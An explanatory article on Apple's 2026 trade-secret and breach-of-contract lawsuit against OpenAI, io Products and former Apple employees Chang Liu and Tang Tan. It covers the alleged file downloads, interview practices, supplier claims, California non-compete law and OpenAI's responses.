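# Apple's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI (Apple v. Liu, 2026)

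## Who are the parties, and how did two business partners end up in court?

In *Apple v. Liu*, Apple, the maker of the iPhone, accuses OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, of stealing its hardware secrets. Apple filed the lawsuit on 10 July 2026 in the San Jose division of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, under case number 5:26-cv-07078. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names five defendants: Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan, former Apple employees who now work for OpenAI; OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit; OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit counterpart; and io Products, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations, and as of early December 2026 no court has decided whether anyone took a trade secret. In October the defendants agreed not to use Apple's confidential information, and on 27 November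 OpenAI countersued. Judge Edward Davila has set the trial for 19 July 2027.

### The two men and io Products

Tan, who goes by Tang Tan, is by far the more senior of the two. He spent 24 years at Apple, where he rose from product designer to vice president in charge of iPhone and Apple Watch design (Herrera, 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive's io Products firm*). He left in 2024 to help found io Products and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer after OpenAI bought the company. Liu was a senior system electrical engineer on the iPhone for eight years. He left Apple on 22 January 2026 to join OpenAI, where he is a "member of technical staff".

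Apple uses the difference in rank between the two men to present them as the bottom and top of a single scheme. It alleges theft at every level of OpenAI, "from members of its Technical Staff to its Chief Hardware Officer". This is a much larger claim than saying two people broke their promises, and it will need more evidence.

Both men signed Apple's Intellectual Property Agreement (IPA), a contract that requires employees to keep Apple's information confidential during and after their employment. Apple is suing them for breaking that contract as well as for taking secrets.

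io Products began in 2024 as a startup for AI devices. Tan's co-founders included Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and Evans Hankey, another veteran of Apple's design team. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying the company, for about $6.5 billion by Apple's account and $6.4 billion by Herrera's. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) dates the acquisition itself to July of that year.

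Apple says io was "the dedicated hardware vehicle for OpenAI" from its founding in 2024, a year before OpenAI bought it. If that is right, what Tan did while leaving Apple may count against OpenAI as well as io, even though OpenAI had not yet bought the startup. Apple also argues that io is now OpenAI under another name. The two share an address in San Francisco, io's chief executive has been an OpenAI employee since 2023, and Apple believes that OpenAI makes io's decisions about hiring, suppliers and products. Apple says it is also suing io because io could otherwise set up another shell company and keep using the secrets there.

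Ive, the most famous person in OpenAI's hardware project, is not a defendant. Neither is Hankey, as Gurman (2026) points out in *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft*. Headlines like Herrera's can make Ive seem like a defendant because they attach his name to the accused firm. His studio is still developing the devices with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*, a report by the news agency AFP in Gulf News.

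### From partners to rivals

In June 2024, two years before the lawsuit, Apple announced at its annual developer conference that it would build ChatGPT into its products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat in the audience while Apple's software head, Craig Federighi, called OpenAI the "pioneer and market leader" in AI. According to Gurman, iPhone users could get ChatGPT's answers through the Siri voice assistant, have it write text, and point the phone's camera at an object to ask about it. Apple later added ChatGPT as an option in its image-making app. The two companies never partnered on hardware.

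Bloomberg, Gurman's employer, reported earlier in 2026 that the deal had not brought OpenAI the benefits it expected and that OpenAI had considered sending Apple a notice of breach of contract. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Herrera writes that Apple announced in January 2026 that it was turning to Google, the developer of the Gemini models, for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features.

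The lawsuit is legally separate from the companies' partnership, though the souring of that partnership may well have made it easier to file. Apple notes in its complaint that a written agreement still governs the use of ChatGPT in its products, that the agreement "is not at issue here", and that the alleged thefts have no connection with it. Apple is not accusing OpenAI of misusing anything it learned by supplying ChatGPT. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* accordingly describes two companies in direct legal conflict while they remain partners.

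The dispute is about people and factories. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. OpenAI says in its countersuit that 400 people have left Apple to work for it, according to Inquisitr. The companies therefore roughly agree on how many people moved, although neither figure shows how many of them work on devices. Some of them were senior, including, according to Gurman, the top executive of Apple's smart-glasses project, who left in June 2026, the month before Apple sued.

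OpenAI also went to the companies that build Apple's products. Apple says that in 2025 OpenAI announced a partnership with Foxconn, which assembles the iPhone, and engaged two established Apple suppliers, Luxshare and Goertek, for components. Those deals are not improper in themselves, since contract manufacturers routinely work for competing brands. Apple objects to what it says OpenAI's people told suppliers and asked of them, using knowledge they had brought from Apple.

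Apple also alleges a motive. It says OpenAI's valuation rose from roughly $29 billion in 2023 to $852 billion in April 2026, and describes a company preparing to sell shares to the public, spending cash quickly and under pressure from investors. Apple argues that OpenAI found building a hardware business from nothing harder than it expected, and so took "unlawful shortcuts". Even if the financial picture is accurate, it shows only that OpenAI had a reason to hurry, and many companies in a hurry hire experienced people without stealing anything.

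### What OpenAI is building

When Apple sued, OpenAI had still not said exactly what its device was. Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*, could report only that the company wanted a way to interact with AI beyond "traditional products and interfaces". According to Apple's complaint, OpenAI had confirmed by November 2025 that its first prototypes were complete. In an October 2026 court filing, OpenAI referred to "a new family of devices designed for the AI era".

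The Bloomberg report *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the most concrete description of OpenAI's first product, a doughnut-shaped smart speaker that will cost more than $300. People inside OpenAI reportedly see it as unlike anything Apple is about to release. Gurman reports that Apple is also working on AI devices, including smart glasses, pendants and AirPods with cameras. OpenAI says in its countersuit that its products threaten to "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf".

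The speaker's novelty would give OpenAI only a limited defense, because Apple does not need to show that OpenAI copied an Apple product. Many of the secrets Apple claims concern manufacturing, such as how to finish metal, how to test a circuit board, and which small supplier can make a certain part. That knowledge could speed up work on a speaker as well as on a phone. But the less the speaker resembles Apple's products, the harder it may be to trace one of its features back to an Apple file.

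### What a trade secret is

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Suppose a bakery sells a popular rye bread. The owner keeps the recipe in a locked drawer and shows it only to the two bakers who need it, who both promise in writing not to share it. The recipe is a trade secret. If a rival pays one of the bakers to photograph it, the rival has committed misappropriation, which covers acquiring a secret by improper means, and also using or disclosing it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it wrongly. If the rival instead buys a loaf and works out the recipe by trial and error, the owner has no claim. The full legal tests are stricter, but the idea is the same. Apple says it protects its secrets with badge-controlled buildings, code names for projects,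 and file access limited to the people on each project.

To get a patent, an inventor must publish how the invention works and satisfy the patent office that it is new and not obvious. The inventor can then stop everyone else from using it, even someone who came up with the same idea independently, for a term that generally ends 20 years after the application. A trade secret requires no application and has no expiry date, but legal protection ends once the secret becomes public, and it does not cover a competitor who discovers the same information by honest means.

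Much of what Apple wants to protect could be protected only as a trade secret. Anyone who buys an iPhone can see its shape and take it apart, but can't tell from the finished phone which designs Apple tried and abandoned. Apple claims this "negative know-how" among its secrets too. A competitor who had it could avoid spending time on the same designs.

### Why California makes the line so hard to draw

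In many American states, employers can ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce these agreements since the nineteenth century. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. The rationale is that people should be free to earn a living at what they do best, and that businesses should have to compete for them. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to make an exception even for narrow non-competes.

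Employers outside California can sometimes also argue that a person who moves to a very similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, whatever anyone intends, and that a court should therefore block the move. A California appeals court rejected this theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would impose a non-compete after the fact on someone who had never agreed to one.

So Apple could not have stopped Tan, Liu or the 400 others from going to OpenAI, but it can protect its information. Workers may take their own skills to a competitor but not their employer's secrets, and the case depends on where the line between the two falls.

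A baker who changes jobs can keep using her skill at judging dough by touch, but she can't take the sheet of paper in the drawer, which belongs to the bakery. Suppose she also remembers that the owner once tried adding honey and had to throw out the whole batch. She hasn't copied anything, and she can't unlearn what she saw. If her new employer suggests honey, it's less clear whether she may say that it's a bad idea.

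Apple accuses Liu of downloading files after leaving the company, which is close to a clear-cut case of copying secrets. Other parts of the complaint are much vaguer. Apple says OpenAI would like to exploit its "secret technology, skills, and business acumen", and it lists "deploying Apple's institutional knowledge in hardware development for OpenAI" among Liu's alleged wrongs. Read broadly, that could describe almost any experienced engineer doing a new job well. Apple concedes that, with so many of its former staff at OpenAI, some of them will naturally know confidential things. But it argues that they must keep that information to themselves, and that OpenAI set out to get it.

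OpenAI focuses on Apple's vaguer claims. It argues, Claims Journal reports, that Apple is trying to restrain employees from leaving for a competitor and is casting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation". On that view, the lawsuit has the effect of a non-compete agreement, which California forbids. The argument has some force against claims about things like "institutional knowledge", but very little against a claim that someone downloaded a file. Apple's lawyer seemed to be aware of this in October, when he told the judge that the company suspected only a few of the 400.

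### Timeline

The case started with a magistrate judge. It was then reassigned to Davila (Mendes, 2026, *Apple's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI reassigned to new judge*), who later set a trial date (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*). *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (The Dispute Index, 2026) covers the August motion and the October agreement.

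- February 2026: Apple writes to OpenAI about its concerns and, by its own account, gets no answer.
- 10 July 2026: Apple files its complaint in San Jose.
- By 23 July 2026: The case passes to Judge Davila.
- 3 August 2026: Apple asks for a preliminary injunction, an order restraining the defendants while the case is pending.
- 13 October 2026: Davila orders OpenAI to speed up handing over documents.
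- 14 October 2026: At a hearing, Davila says he is "highly likely" to grant an injunction.
- 16 October 2026: Davila approves the defendants' agreement not to use Apple's information, which makes the injunction request moot.
- 28 October 2026: Davila sets the trial date.
- 27 November 2026: OpenAI countersues and withdraws its motion to dismiss Apple's case.
- 30 November 2026: AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI detailed in latest suit* (2026) covers a further Apple filing.
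- 19 July 2027: The trial is due to begin.

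## What does Apple say Chang Liu did, and what is the answer?

Apple's accusations against Chang Liu are the most specific in the case. In paragraphs 55 to 67 of its complaint, Apple says he left with one of its computers, found he could still open the company's file storage, and downloaded dozens of engineering files while developing hardware for OpenAI. Apple also says he coached Alyssa Peng, a colleague who was about to follow him to OpenAI. OpenAI replies that Apple failed to shut off his access and that Apple staff kept asking him for help after he left. It has published messages in which they ask for help, but the messages explain very little about the downloads.

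### The handover

Liu resigned on Thursday 22 January 2026 and was to start at OpenAI the following Tuesday. In paragraphs 4 and 55, Apple says he didn't respond when it tried to schedule an exit interview, have him sign a confidentiality reminder, and confirm that he had returned his devices. He kept at least one Apple computer. Within hours, according to paragraph 56, he wrote to Peng, who still worked at Apple, "I still have another computer". Apple says he planned to use it to look at confidential information that he and Peng could discuss that evening.

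OpenAI's 3 August blog post, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), reprints some of Liu's iMessages from the weeks around his departure, and they make his exit look less evasive. On his last day, he and an Apple colleague, whose name OpenAI removed, were copying his files onto a 64-gigabyte drive. The next morning the colleague was back in the office trying to send the files by AirDrop, Apple's wireless file transfer. Liu suggested taking everything else in his iCloud folder, because he sometimes found important notes there. On 26 January he offered to stay signed in to iCloud on a laptop the colleague was using, in case the copying took longer. The colleague signed him out on 30 January and told him no copy of his things remained on the machine.

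Apple accepts much of this. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes Apple's August motion for a preliminary injunction, in which Apple says Liu at first seemed "cooperative and aware of his obligations" and helped return files from his personal iCloud account. But the published messages do not cover the exit interview, the unsigned reminder or a second computer. The laptop the colleague had was evidently not the one Apple says Liu kept.

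### The bug and the 37 documents

On or around 9 February, about two weeks into his new job, Liu tried to open Apple's network storage, a collection of engineering files that Apple keeps with an outside cloud company, and succeeded. He told Peng, "LOL, I found out I can access" it, and called this "so funny". She answered, "I'm ready" (paragraph 57).

Apple blames a "rare, previously unknown authentication bug". Authentication is how a system checks a user's identity, and Liu should have failed that check once he no longer worked there. Apple gives few technical details in the complaint, but it says that his unreturned laptop had logged in to Apple's network before he left, and it faults him for not deleting "the program that allowed the access". That suggests software on the laptop kept a login that should have expired. In a footnote, Apple says that it quickly fixed the bug and that its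 server logs show only a few other affected users, none of whom appears to have opened or taken confidential files.

Liu then selected and downloaded presentations, spreadsheets and PDFs, many of them marked confidential, according to paragraph 58. One compilation had more than a thousand pages about work he and others had done at Apple. He also sent Peng links to particular project folders. Paragraph 59 describes a presentation on making and testing logic boards, the circuit boards that carry a device's main chips. It includes photographs, explains how to read the test data, and lists the equipment that can diagnose each fault.

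Apple's August filings are more exact. According to Daring Fireball's summary, they say Liu accessed the storage on five occasions, the last on 27 April, and downloaded 37 documents. Apple supported this with a declaration from Daniel Roffman, a digital forensics specialist, whose heavily redacted record documents the access file by file. Liu had left Apple more than three months before the last access. Peng had left eleven days before it, so he can't have been helping her prepare for her OpenAI interview that time.

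### What Apple's staff asked him

OpenAI says Apple "only now admits" that its employees contacted Liu for help. The published messages show that they did, and some are embarrassing for Apple, which says it guards its secrets closely.

On the evening of 26 January, California time, the colleague asked Liu about a decision on what Apple would ship, and Liu explained that the schedule had settled it. He hadn't started at OpenAI yet, but by their next exchange, on 13 February, he had worked there for more than two weeks. The colleague wanted a "brief refresh" on a technical point and the name of an electrical engineer who might understand it. Liu answered as best he could and joked that the people who knew were "in my court now", which seems to mean that they had also left Apple. The colleague, who still worked at Apple, apparently also texted him part of an Apple schematic, or circuit diagram,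 that evening.

On 5 March the colleague asked which component powered another. Liu named a folder, described a power diagram inside it, and listed people to contact. The colleague had copied in others at Apple, and one person on the thread objected that "this is highly irregular" and asked to be removed. The colleague then moved the discussion inside Apple.

These messages give Liu an innocent reason for handling some Apple information after he left. They also weaken the complaint's portrayal of him as cutting himself off from Apple while secretly taking its files. But a colleague who asked where a file was did not thereby give him permission to download 37 others. Liu's Intellectual Property Agreement required Apple's written consent before he used or disclosed its confidential information, and a request for a quick refresher is hard to read as that consent. Apple says in its August motion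 that such exchanges "cannot explain" the repeated downloads, which seems right on the published evidence.

Daring Fireball goes further and says the published messages concern only files in iCloud, which Apple isn't suing over. That isn't quite true of the March exchange, in which Liu sends the colleague to "our team box folder". Apple hasn't named its outside storage company, but Daring Fireball is almost certain it is Box, which Apple staff use widely. If so, at least one message concerns the storage at the center of the case.

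The message gives both sides some support. It shows an Apple employee relying on Liu to find things in the storage six weeks after he left, and he may have just remembered where the diagram was. But Apple says he had known for almost a month that he could still get in. He didn't mention it then, and he doesn't tell anyone at Apple about it in any of the messages OpenAI published, which fits Apple's claim in paragraph 61 that he never reported the problem.

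### Whose fault was the access?

OpenAI also argues that "residual access", meaning access that continues after someone leaves the company, is a common problem at Apple because Apple handles departures badly. OpenAI says that former employees who are trying to do the right thing still have Apple files "despite not wanting them or even being aware of them".

That may not contradict Apple's claim that the bug is "rare", because the two companies may be talking about different systems. Apple staff keep work files in iCloud under their personal accounts, which Daring Fireball calls unusual, so some files could easily remain there after a person leaves. Apple says in a footnote to its motion that the downloads it is suing over "are not based on iCloud activity" and came from the outside storage company. Leftover iCloud files could therefore be common at Apple even if the storage bug is rare.

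Even if residual access is common in both systems, it doesn't give a former employee any new right to copy confidential files. OpenAI's point may still help its defense, because Apple must show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, and that is harder if it routinely leaves former staff with access. But this criticism of Apple's security doesn't explain what Liu was doing in the storage in April.

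OpenAI has suggested that the downloads might have happened because Liu's devices synced with Apple's storage without his knowledge, according to Cult of Mac. This is possible in principle, since a sync program can copy many files without any action by the user, and it would fit with Apple's remark about a program that Liu should have deleted. But it fits badly with the links he allegedly sent Peng and with the "LOL" message, which shows, if Apple has quoted it fairly, that he knew about the access from 9 February. The storage company's logs might help settle the matter, since a sync program tends to copy whole folders at once, while a person tends to open files one at a time.

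Apple rejected OpenAI's explanations in a brief of 19 August. MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) quotes Apple as calling the defense "distortion, speculation, and improper extrinsic evidence". The "extrinsic evidence" refers to text messages that OpenAI had attached to its motion to dismiss. Apple argued that the judge could consider only the complaint at that stage. That argument wouldn't keep the messages out of a trial.

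### What he told Alyssa Peng

Peng worked at Apple until 16 April 2026 and then joined OpenAI. She isn't a defendant, but much of the case against Liu depends on what he wrote to her. Apple says in paragraph 62 that for months she sent him frequent updates on active projects, engineering details and decisions about vendors, while he worked on competing hardware. It also says that within weeks of leaving Apple, Liu used her Apple work computer, which was still connected to the company's network.

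Apple describes three pieces of advice that Liu gave her before she left:

- **Copying files.** In paragraph 63, Apple says he coached her on how to get at and copy files from Apple workstations "to avoid trouble with the security team", and pointed her to specific project folders.
- **Preparing for the interview.** In paragraphs 64 and 65, it says he told her which confidential material to study for her OpenAI interview. He warned her that another Apple employee had "fumbled" questions from Tang Tan about a secret, unreleased product.
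- **Changing apps.** In paragraph 66, it says he told her to move their private conversation to LINE, a messaging app, so that Apple wouldn't find it.

OpenAI doesn't mention Peng in its post of 3 August, and the messages it published contain nothing about her interview, copying files for her, or LINE. So far, only Apple has given a detailed public account of these points.

Some parts of Apple's account are stronger than others. Liu was free to recruit Peng and to tell her what an interview was like, and people preparing for interviews naturally review their old projects. It would be a problem if he told her to study secret files about products that Apple hadn't announced. Apple also says he downloaded some of the material for her, but it says this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but can't yet show firsthand. The phrase "avoid trouble with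 the security team" sounds bad, but it is only part of a sentence, and the surrounding messages could make it sound better or worse.

### How Apple came to read the messages

Apple says it found the messages on laptops it owned. Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026) adds that Apple found the storage bug while investigating Liu and Peng's messages to each other, so the investigation did not start with the downloads. Whether Apple was allowed to read the messages is a separate dispute.

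Apple says Liu suggested switching to LINE in order to avoid detection. OpenAI could argue that he suggested it to Peng to keep OpenAI's business off an Apple machine. He had that concern about iMessage, which copies a conversation to every device signed in to the same account. On 26 January he warned his colleague to sign him out of iMessage on the work laptop, because "my new company stuff" might show up there. That was a sensible precaution. Both motives for suggesting LINE are possible, and Apple hasn't published the message in which he proposed the switch.

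### Did any of it reach OpenAI's work?

Downloading a file can breach a contract, and can amount to misappropriation, even if nobody ever uses the file. When Apple sued, it had little evidence that Liu had used any particular document at OpenAI. On 31 August, Apple said it had found a document he had used there. 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals ‘shocking evidence’ from ex-employee’s MacBook in OpenAI suit* describes the filing, which Apple based on an early inspection of a laptop Liu had used.

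The document is a circuit schematic. *Apple's New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Juli Clover of MacRumors, who reports Apple's account. Apple says Liu downloaded the schematic in March, ran it through LTspice, a circuit simulator, and told people that the simulation was for work on power conversion. He did this on a Mac mini, and Apple found out when the Mac mini later synced with the MacBook he had taken from Apple. So Apple itself says that Liu's devices synced. Syncing might explain how a file reached a particular machine, but it can't explain someone running a simulation and telling others about it.

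Apple also says that other people at OpenAI knew he still had access to its storage, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026). This could matter more than the schematic. Tsai remarks that there seems to be a lot of evidence against Liu, "but Apple is suing OpenAI". If colleagues or managers knew where the schematic came from and let him carry on, OpenAI could no longer present this as one engineer's private mistake. (Apple's further claim, that Liu and OpenAI destroyed evidence, is a separate fight.)

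OpenAI told the court the same day that the dispute was "a mess of Apple's own making" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*). Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac, also quoted by Tsai, took this to mean that OpenAI wasn't denying it had used Apple's information, only blaming Apple for failing to protect it. He may have read too much into a brief filed on the same day as the new evidence. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had made a general denial, writing that "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets", but it didn't mention the schematic.

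Liu gave his own account in a September declaration, which is a written statement made under penalty of perjury. The News International's *Apple's new evidence sparks pushback from OpenAI lawyers* (2026) reports that the declaration covers the device activity and messages Apple had cited against him, but the article doesn't report what he says about them. The defendants asked the judge to throw out a new declaration by Roffman, who they said had quoted Liu's messages selectively, or else to give Liu's account equal weight. Apple responded on 5 October by accusing OpenAI of improperly adding new arguments (Mendes, 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI of improperly adding new arguments to trade secrets case*). The full message threads would show whether Roffman quoted Liu fairly, but so far the public has seen only the messages each side chose.

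## What does Apple say about Tang Tan, job interviews and suppliers?

Even if Apple proves all of Liu's downloads, they could be the work of one engineer. To show that OpenAI itself was stealing, Apple relies on its claims about Tang Tan, OpenAI's interviews with Apple employees, and at least two Apple suppliers. In July, Apple supported the interview claims with short quotations from messages it had found on its own laptops, but it quoted nothing to support its claims about the suppliers. Its case against Tan became much more serious on 30 November, when it told the court that he had copied his entire work computer.

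### The copied MacBook

Apple's first account of what Tan took gave little detail. In paragraph 9 of the complaint, Apple says that Tan was already seeing OpenAI or its "collaborators" in the months before he left, and that their talks covered meetings with one of Apple's important suppliers. Apple says he also began emailing himself information about suppliers and Apple's internal summaries of the consumer electronics industry. It doesn't quote the emails or say how many there were. An executive might email himself an industry summary just to read it at home, so Apple's suspicion depends heavily on the timing.

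The November filing is a proposed amended complaint, which Apple needs the judge's permission to file. *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apple alleges Tan copied his work MacBook onto a personal MacBook Air in late January 2024, less than two weeks before his last day, using Migration Assistant, Apple's tool for moving files between Macs. Apple says the copy included his whole work email account and tens of thousands of confidential files, including mock-ups of possible future products, costs for individual components, and lists of employees' salaries and ratings. Apple had already claimed this kind of personnel data as a secret in July, because a competitor could use it to choose whom to recruit.

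Tan's alleged use of the files is harder to explain innocently than the copying itself, since someone leaving a job may copy everything on a work laptop to avoid losing private things kept there. IT之家's *苹果升级对OpenAI的诉讼，指控前高管唐坦离职前拷贝了数万份机密文件* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes this alleged use in more detail. Apple says that from April 2024 he consulted the files for more than a year, searching for them by Apple's codenames and internal terms. In October 2024 he allegedly looked for Apple Watch costs and opened a presentation on the watch's profit margin that had a confidentiality notice on every page. Apple also says he put iPhone and Apple Watch manufacturing costs into slides about the cost of the defendants' own devices, forwarded material containing Apple's secrets to colleagues, and tried to remove the confidentiality labels from some documents.

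Cost figures like these would be useful even to a company making a speaker. Analysts publish estimates of what an iPhone's parts cost, but someone who knows what Apple pays can tell whether a supplier is offering a good price.

The defendants say the files got there through accidental and unavoidable syncing with a personal iCloud account. As with Liu's schematic, syncing can't explain what Apple says happened to the files afterwards, and Migration Assistant runs only if a user starts it. So far, only Apple's description of the forensic evidence is public. If the judge allows the new complaint, the defendants will have 30 days to respond after Apple files it.

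The filing also puts Tan's credibility in question. On 30 August he swore that he had taken "diligent steps" to remove all Apple information from his personal devices, which Apple now calls "plainly false". According to IT之家, Apple says he moved some of the files to an external drive in May 2025, the month OpenAI announced it was buying io, and only then deleted them from the MacBook Air. Apple says he acknowledged the drive only after it asked about it during the lawsuit. The deletion fits his sworn statement, but the copy on the drive doesn't, unless he later erased that too. (Tan is also a defendant in a separate trade-secret case by iyO, a maker of ear-worn devices, according to MacTech (2026).)

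### What OpenAI asked in interviews

A job interview can be a good way to get at a competitor's secrets. The candidate still works for the competitor, can open its files the night before, and wants to impress. At OpenAI, some interviewers used to work at Apple and know what to ask. OpenAI can also keep whatever it learns from candidates it turns down.

Ordinary engineering interviews also cover past work. An interviewer might ask how a candidate traced a fault or chose between two designs, and the candidate can usually answer by discussing a product already on sale. One rough test of whether a question goes beyond assessing the candidate is whether the interviewer would want the answer even from someone he did not intend to hire.

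By that test, the question Apple attributes to Tan looks bad. Apple says he asked "What's the plan[?]" for an unannounced product, using an internal codename. The answer would reveal far more about Apple's plans than about the candidate. But Apple doesn't say whether the quote comes from one of Tan's messages or from someone else's account of the interview.

In paragraph 69, Apple describes an employee who took screenshots and downloaded files about a highly confidential project in the hours before an interview with Tan, who then asked about the same project. Apple could have seen the screenshots and downloads on its own systems, but it doesn't explain how it knows what Tan asked, and it infers that the employee gathered the files for him. Liu's message about a candidate who "fumbled" Tan's questions on a secret product somewhat supports that inference, though Liu was apparently passing on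 someone else's experience.

Apple has better evidence about the "show and tell" sessions, because it quotes the requests. Tan told one candidate to "bring some parts [she] worked on", and suggested batteries, main logic boards, shields and systems-in-package, which combine several chips in one unit. Apple says OpenAI's interviewers asked for "Actual parts" to use as "props", including housings and back glass in different colours. One candidate was surprised that people had brought parts, saying he "didn't know we could take those from the office". Elsewhere, the complaint quotes this as "didn't even know". The difference is trivial, but odd in a complaint that relies so much on short quotations.

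The quotations don't show which parts people brought. Anyone can buy an iPhone and take out the battery, so a part from a phone already on sale may reveal little, even if the candidate had no right to take it from the office. A prototype, or a housing in a colour Apple never sold, could reveal more. Apple doesn't identify any unreleased part that a candidate took to OpenAI.

OpenAI also asked candidates in writing for a "Technical Deep Dive" presentation, with "slides (required)", and for prototypes and "CAD/design artifacts". CAD files are computer models that give a part's exact dimensions. OpenAI wanted candidates to cover how they chose components, what software they used to design and simulate systems, and how they selected and worked with vendors.

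None of the phrases Apple quotes from these instructions contains the word "Apple". OpenAI could have sent the same list to an engineer from any company, and a candidate could answer the question about software by naming a commercially available program. But an engineer who has spent ten years at Apple is unlikely to have prototypes from anywhere else. If OpenAI routinely sent these instructions to candidates, they are also better evidence about OpenAI as a company than a remark by one interviewer.

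OpenAI replied in August that Tan "has always been clear with the team" that OpenAI does not want other companies' confidential information and must not use it. It published no message in which he said so. Even if he did, telling his team wouldn't warn a candidate who was deciding what to bring to an interview. Many technology companies tell candidates in writing not to reveal an employer's secrets. Apple says it has seen no evidence that OpenAI took steps like this, but it has mostly seen what people left on Apple's own machines. The judge has ordered OpenAI to hand over its interview guides, which may show whether it warned candidates.

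OpenAI also argues that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the lawsuit is really about Apple's struggle to keep its engineers. Apple may well be worried about losing them, and the questions about tools and vendors look fairly ordinary. But a request to bring prototypes from a current employer doesn't look ordinary, at least without a clear instruction to leave anything secret behind.

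### Advice on leaving Apple

Apple says Tan kept or obtained an internal document for managers, labeled "Need to Know", that describes the security checks Apple makes when an employee leaves. Tan and his colleagues allegedly shared it with recruits before the recruits gave notice. The document could help a recruit hide evidence of copied files, or help an honest one make sure she returns everything.

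Apple quotes OpenAI staff calling the document "a checklist that Tang put together", which suggests that some of them thought he had written it. Apple says it is clearly an Apple document, which the judge or a jury could check fairly easily by comparing the two texts. Apple also says the document expressly mentions employees' duties under the Intellectual Property Agreement. If it is Apple's, Tan could hardly claim he didn't know about those duties.

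According to the complaint, Tan also warned recruits not to tell Apple that they were going to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) quotes the reason as "so they can stay at Apple as long as they can", but those words are Apple's, not Tan's. Apple does quote advice on avoiding the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple removes a departing employee immediately instead of letting them work the usual two weeks. Apple says those two weeks give people more time with its secrets. OpenAI also allegedly told recruits that they "won't sign anything at the exit interview", and to let OpenAI know "asap" if Apple asked them to.

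Much of this could be ordinary career advice. Employees generally don't have to name their next employer, they may want two more weeks' pay, and lawyers often tell people not to sign new papers on their way out. Apple's account is also a little strange, because it objects in paragraph 84 that OpenAI helps people stay for the full two weeks, but in paragraph 85 treats leaving without two weeks' notice as a sign of evasion. Either could help someone hide a theft, but people who leave without notice aren't following the advice to stay. The quoted messages show that OpenAI advised recruits on how to leave, but Apple is only inferring that it did so to conceal theft.

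### The metal finish and the battery supplier

After shaping a metal case, a factory gives the surface a particular color and feel, for example by polishing it or putting it through chemical baths. A competitor can examine the finished case but may not be able to work out the steps or settings that produced it. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Apple cares so much about a metal finishing* says Apple is defending "the whole innovation process" as well as the finish itself.

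Apple says it developed its multi-step finishing techniques over many years and works on them with an outside partner. The partner's contracts forbid it from doing the same confidential work for other companies or using certain facilities for anyone but Apple. According to paragraphs 80 to 82, OpenAI, alone or with io, had the partner carry out Apple's process anyway and misled it into thinking Apple had given permission. Apple says Tan and other former executives knew about the restrictions.

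This could be one of Apple's strongest claims. It concerns a specific process and items that a factory made for OpenAI, and nobody could describe lying to a supplier as using one's general skills. But Apple doesn't name the supplier, give a date, say who misled the supplier or quote any messages. Apple may have heard the story from the supplier, which would have a reason to say that OpenAI deceived it, because if it wasn't deceived, it may have knowingly broken its contract. OpenAI might also argue that the supplier was using its own expertise.

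The claim about a second supplier, which works with Apple on power and batteries, is weaker. Apple says OpenAI approached the supplier using Apple's internal terminology and asked questions "that only Apple-insiders would know to ask", but it doesn't quote any of them. Former Apple engineers will use Apple's vocabulary, and they can ask a supplier what it can make. The questions would be misuse only if the engineers relied on something secret, such as the specification of an unreleased battery. OpenAI didn't address either supplier in its August post, though it has since accused Apple of pressuring suppliers the two companies share.

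### How far does it go?

Apple said in July that it had found only "the tip of the iceberg", and repeated the phrase in November. On 3 August it told the court that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI dismissed these claims as "vague accusations".

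Eleven people are fewer than 3% of the roughly 400 who moved. "Kept or used" also covers conduct as different as leaving a forgotten file in iCloud and building a circuit from it. Apple seems to have suspected more people at first. Shortly after it sued, its lawyers wrote to about a tenth of the 400, according to unnamed people cited in The Irish Times' *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026). A letter doesn't show that its recipient did anything wrong.

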